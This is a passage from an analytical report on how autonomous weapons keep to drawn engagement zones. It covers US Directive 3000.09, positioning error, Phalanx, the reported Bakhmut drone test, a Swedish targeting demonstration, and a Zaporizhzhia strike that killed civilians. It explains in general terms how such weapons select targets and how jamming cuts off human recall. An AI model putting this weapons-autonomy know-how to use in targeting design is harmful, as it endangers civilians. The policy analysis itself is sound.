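The US military already has a mandatory rule on two of the four limits. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires testing to ensure that autonomous weapons complete their engagements within a timeframe and geographic area consistent with the intentions of commanders and operators. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from its operator before continuing. The original 2012 edition mentioned only the timeframe, and the department added the geographic area when it reissued the directive in January 2023.

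If a weapon is pursuing a tank that drives out of the area the weapon's commander intended, the 2023 edition requires the weapon to break off or ask for instructions. If the enemy is jamming its radio link, it cannot ask, so it has to break off. The December 2025 UN draft is less specific. It calls for a way to deactivate the weapon in time or a mechanism that disables it, but does not link either to the edge of the area.

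Like the UN drafts, the directive leaves numerical limits to commanders. It sets no cap on engagements and does not restrict weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature. It does not ban weapons that target people, although it applies stricter rules to them. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. The directive exempts some supervised defensive systems, but only if they target equipment rather than people.

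These rules bind only the department. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for an urgent military need, and the department can rewrite the directive without asking Congress or other countries. Any amendment made since January 2023 would override the wording described above.

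## What happens when autonomous weapons attack inside a drawn zone

An autonomous weapon stays inside a zone by comparing its estimated position with a boundary that a person entered before launch. The boundary can protect people outside it if the estimate is accurate enough. People inside it depend on the other limits, or on someone who is watching and can still intervene.

### How a weapon keeps to its boundary

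Designs differ, but the general sequence is:

1. A person sets the boundary, the period, the target profile and perhaps a maximum number of attacks.
2. The weapon estimates its position from satellite signals, its own motion sensors or a comparison of the ground below with stored images.
3. It compares what its sensors detect with the target profile and estimates whether the object is inside the boundary.
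4. When it reaches the edge, runs out of time or uses up its attacks, it stops attacking. It may then return, land, disarm itself or ask for instructions.

If satellite signals fail, a weapon that relies on motion sensors has a more uncertain estimate of its position the longer it flies. It could leave the zone while still estimating that it was inside. A cautiously designed weapon would stop attacking once the uncertainty grew too large, but an enemy could then end the attack by jamming the signals, so armed forces have a reason to accept more risk.

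Small zones need more accurate positioning than large ones. Suppose a weapon's estimated position may be wrong by up to 500 metres in any direction. To keep the weapon inside a square 10 kilometres wide, the commander would have to program a square 9 kilometres wide and give up 19 per cent of the area. In a square 1 kilometre wide, the same margin would leave no usable area.

The weapon must also estimate the position of the target, which may be outside the zone even when the weapon is inside. *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), by the Swedish software company Scaleout, explains that this estimate gets less accurate with distance and in poor light.

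An autonomous weapon that loses its radio link can still follow a boundary stored on board, but no one can move that boundary or recall the weapon if a school bus drives into the zone after launch.

### Phalanx, a zone around a ship

Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy introduced in 1980, avoids many of these problems. It shoots down missiles that get past a warship's other defences, at a range of about 1.5 kilometres. A missile flying at the speed of sound covers that distance in less than five seconds, so the crew can put the gun in automatic mode instead of approving each burst. The crew stays on the ship and can switch the gun off.

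The zone is centred on the warship's gun, whose radar measures the range directly, so a satellite failure can't move the boundary. The targets are also distinctive, since few civilian objects fly towards a warship as fast and at the same height as these targets do.

In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the Phalanx gun on the frigate USS Jarrett mistakenly fired at chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that the battleship USS Missouri had released to confuse an incoming missile. Several rounds hit the Missouri. A burst ends so quickly that an operator who sees the mistake may only be able to stop the next burst.

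Other weapons also attack distinctive targets, but over a larger area. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, can find and attack radar transmitters whose location was unknown at launch, according to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом сам обрав ціль* (2026). Its users therefore need to know much more about a distant area than a Phalanx crew needs to know about the sea around their ship.

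### The test near Bakhmut

In 2024 a Ukrainian test reportedly largely removed the restriction on targets and left the area as the main limit. New Scientist published the original account on 10 June 2026, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). The magazine's source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the owner of a Ukrainian drone company, who spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, as Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports.

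In a test near Bakhmut, ten quadcopters flew towards the front with instructions to destroy everything they encountered and killed two Russian soldiers, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). Castellanos-Jankiewicz's *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026) reports at least two deaths. In August, Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) placed the test near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, and still treated it as unconfirmed.

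Kokhanovskyy's description implies that people chose the area before launch. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said, referring to whatever the drones found in "this particular area". It is unclear how large the area was or whether anyone set a time limit. Small quadcopters usually can't fly for more than about an hour, so battery life would have limited the attack anyway. If each drone carried a single explosive charge, the group could make at most ten attacks.

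Nobody could intervene during the trial. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying that there was no connection to the drones and no video. His company has not repeated the trial.

"Everything" can't be quite literal, because the software had to distinguish targets from the background. But if the target profile covered any person, it would have included medics, wounded soldiers and anyone trying to surrender, which is the core of the Red Cross's objection to autonomous weapons that target people. The safety of any civilians in the area would have depended on the launch team being right that it was empty, and some residents often stay behind even in front-line towns.

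The accounts don't report any civilian deaths, but they also don't show that the drones stayed inside the boundary, because a drone that strayed outside would have sent back no sign of it.

### The Swedish demonstration

The Swedish case involved much more supervision. In January 2026, a small drone carrying Scaleout's software detected several objects at a Swedish test range, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and attacked it with explosives. According to InternetUA, the drone belonged to ALMA, a project of the arms manufacturer BAE Systems. 24 Канал's *Шведський стартап розробив малу ШІ-модель для автономного розпізнавання й атаки цілей дронами* (2026) describes ALMA as an effort to build cheap one-way attack drones.

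People defined the drone's mission, set its parameters and pressed the button to start. Amir (2026) reports in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that the drone relied on a map drawn by people. InternetUA does not give the size of the area or a time limit.

Reports seem to conflict on whether a person could have intervened. *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* (Downing, 2026) describes the drones as having no external communications, while InternetUA says that Scaleout kept a continuous connection and a pilot on standby, who was not needed. Both could be true if the link was a safety measure that the drone did not use to choose its target, or the reports may describe different flights. Scaleout itself describes a test at Karlskoga on a different aircraft, in which the targets were missile-launching, command and radar vehicles and no operator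 was involved during the pursuit.

The demonstration is good evidence that a small onboard computer can find, rank and attack a vehicle without a person choosing it. But it provides little evidence about boundaries, because InternetUA does not describe the drone reaching the edge of the zone or meeting a civilian vehicle. BAE did not mention the strike in its press release about the event.

A weapon that ranks objects will always put one first, even if none is a lawful target, so it also needs a minimum standard below which it attacks nothing. The software may also change between missions. 24 Канал reports that Scaleout's models can be adapted from desert to city within a day. This could reduce mistakes in the city, but a commander might then rely on an error rate measured with an earlier version.

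### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed a 19-year-old student and two men near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. The New York Times reported in August that AI had guided it, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the evidence. Ukrainian investigators found no antenna for contact with an operator, but they found a camera and a small Nvidia computer holding images of the terrain, which the drone could use to stay on course. They also said the drone's code showed which kinds of target it had been trained to recognise.

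The label "fully autonomous" in Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) needs some qualification. Meduza and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) both report that operators directed the drone to a specific place. According to the Ukrainian account, the AI's task was to pick the final target there, such as a propane tank.

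The drone may never have reached its target. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that it hit a wall on its way to the petrol station and that the debris killed the three civilians. Castellanos-Jankiewicz similarly writes that it failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering people. If so, the immediate cause was a navigation or steering failure on the way to a target in a city, which could also happen to a drone with a human pilot.

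Neither Meduza nor Castellanos-Jankiewicz mentions a drawn zone, so there is no basis for saying that a boundary failed in the petrol station attack. A zone around the station probably wouldn't have saved anyone, because the people sheltering nearby would have been inside it. The Red Cross's proposal to limit targets to objects that are military objectives by nature would have prevented the attack if Russia had followed it.

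The evidence comes mainly from one side in the war. Reporters photographed computers in the wreckage of two other drones, but the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians doesn't appear in the New York Times article. Meduza reports that Ukraine is also testing systems that select their own targets in Crimea, with no reported deaths.

### Testing each limit when conditions change

In none of these three cases is a weapon known to have left its zone or attacked civilians who entered after launch. Those failures are still only predicted, though it is well established that supervised defences have misidentified targets. But with so few known cases, and no video from the drones near Bakhmut, the lack of examples is weak evidence that boundaries are reliable.

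Exercises can explore what the cases leave out, and the UN Institute for Disarmament Research published a set of them in June 2026. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) describes fictional military situations on land, at sea and in the air, and leaves the legal conclusions to users. In each situation, conditions such as civilian presence, the reliability of intelligence and the state of communications can be favourable, adverse or uncertain. Planners can also use a situation to work out technical requirements, including how precisely a weapon must keep to its boundary.

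The same method applies to an invented example in which a drone may hunt mobile rocket launchers for one hour in a square 10 kilometres wide and may attack twice.

In the favourable case, the civilians have left and the link works. The area limit provides most of the protection because it keeps the drone away from people elsewhere. Even a poor target profile would endanger few civilians, though it could still endanger surrendering soldiers.

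In the adverse version, jamming cuts the link and, after 20 minutes, 12 lorries carrying evacuees enter the zone, where the area limit no longer protects them. If the drone meets all 12 and has an independent 2 per cent chance of wrongly attacking each one, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is about one in five. If it were instead told to attack everything, as reported near Bakhmut, it would probably destroy two lorries before the cap stopped it. The target profile therefore matters most in this case, and the cap limits the damage if the profile fails.

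A 15-minute time limit would have ended the search before the lorries arrived. But in that time, a drone that flies at 60 kilometres an hour and scans a strip 500 metres wide can cover only 7.5 of the zone's 100 square kilometres, so it could easily miss the launchers.

If the evacuees stop beside a real launcher, all four limits could allow the attack. The launcher is a valid target inside the zone, the time limit has not expired, and the weapon has attacks left. To protect the evacuees, someone would have to see them and call off the strike, or the weapon would need a separate way to detect bystanders and hold fire.

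When reports conflict about whether civilians are present, the decision to launch matters more than any setting. Persi Paoli and colleagues note that the Red Cross recommends using autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. A commander following that advice would not launch until someone had checked the area for them.

### Jamming, speed and the shortage of pilots

Armed forces want autonomy partly because jamming can make remotely piloted drones useless by cutting their link to the operator. A weapon that chooses its own target can continue without that link, and a boundary at least limits where it can attack. This is probably the best military argument for bounded autonomy, but jamming also prevents the operator from calling off an attack.

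Speed matters most in defence, as with Phalanx. When the target is a parked vehicle, a person often has time to look at an image of it before it moves.

A force with too few pilots can also benefit from automation while leaving the final decision to people. Small Wars Journal describes a planned battery of 64 interceptor drones that would need people only at the last step. One person might then supervise several drones, if the communication links work and the targets don't all arrive at once.

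Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026) argues that autonomous weapons could reduce risks to soldiers and strike military targets more precisely. It describes deliberate use against civilians as the gravest danger. A boundary does not protect civilians from such use, because the attacker decides where to draw it.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz is more concerned about responsibility. Once a drone loses contact, only decisions made before launch can count towards a person's liability, and international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack. A commander is therefore unlikely to face prosecution if the weapon kills someone unforeseeably. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants enforceable duties for states and liability for the companies that build the weapons.

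Recorded limits would at least let investigators examine the commander's decision, but would help much less if the limits were sensible and the software made an unexpected mistake.

Investigators can sometimes check what a jammed drone saw or targeted, because a drone can store recordings and its computer sometimes survives the strike. Castellanos-Jankiewicz's claim that nobody can verify this, even afterwards, is therefore too strong as a general rule. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators could examine the stored images and code because the computer was not encrypted. But knowing which objects a drone was trained to recognise doesn't establish what its camera detected in the last seconds, and an explosion may destroy any recording.
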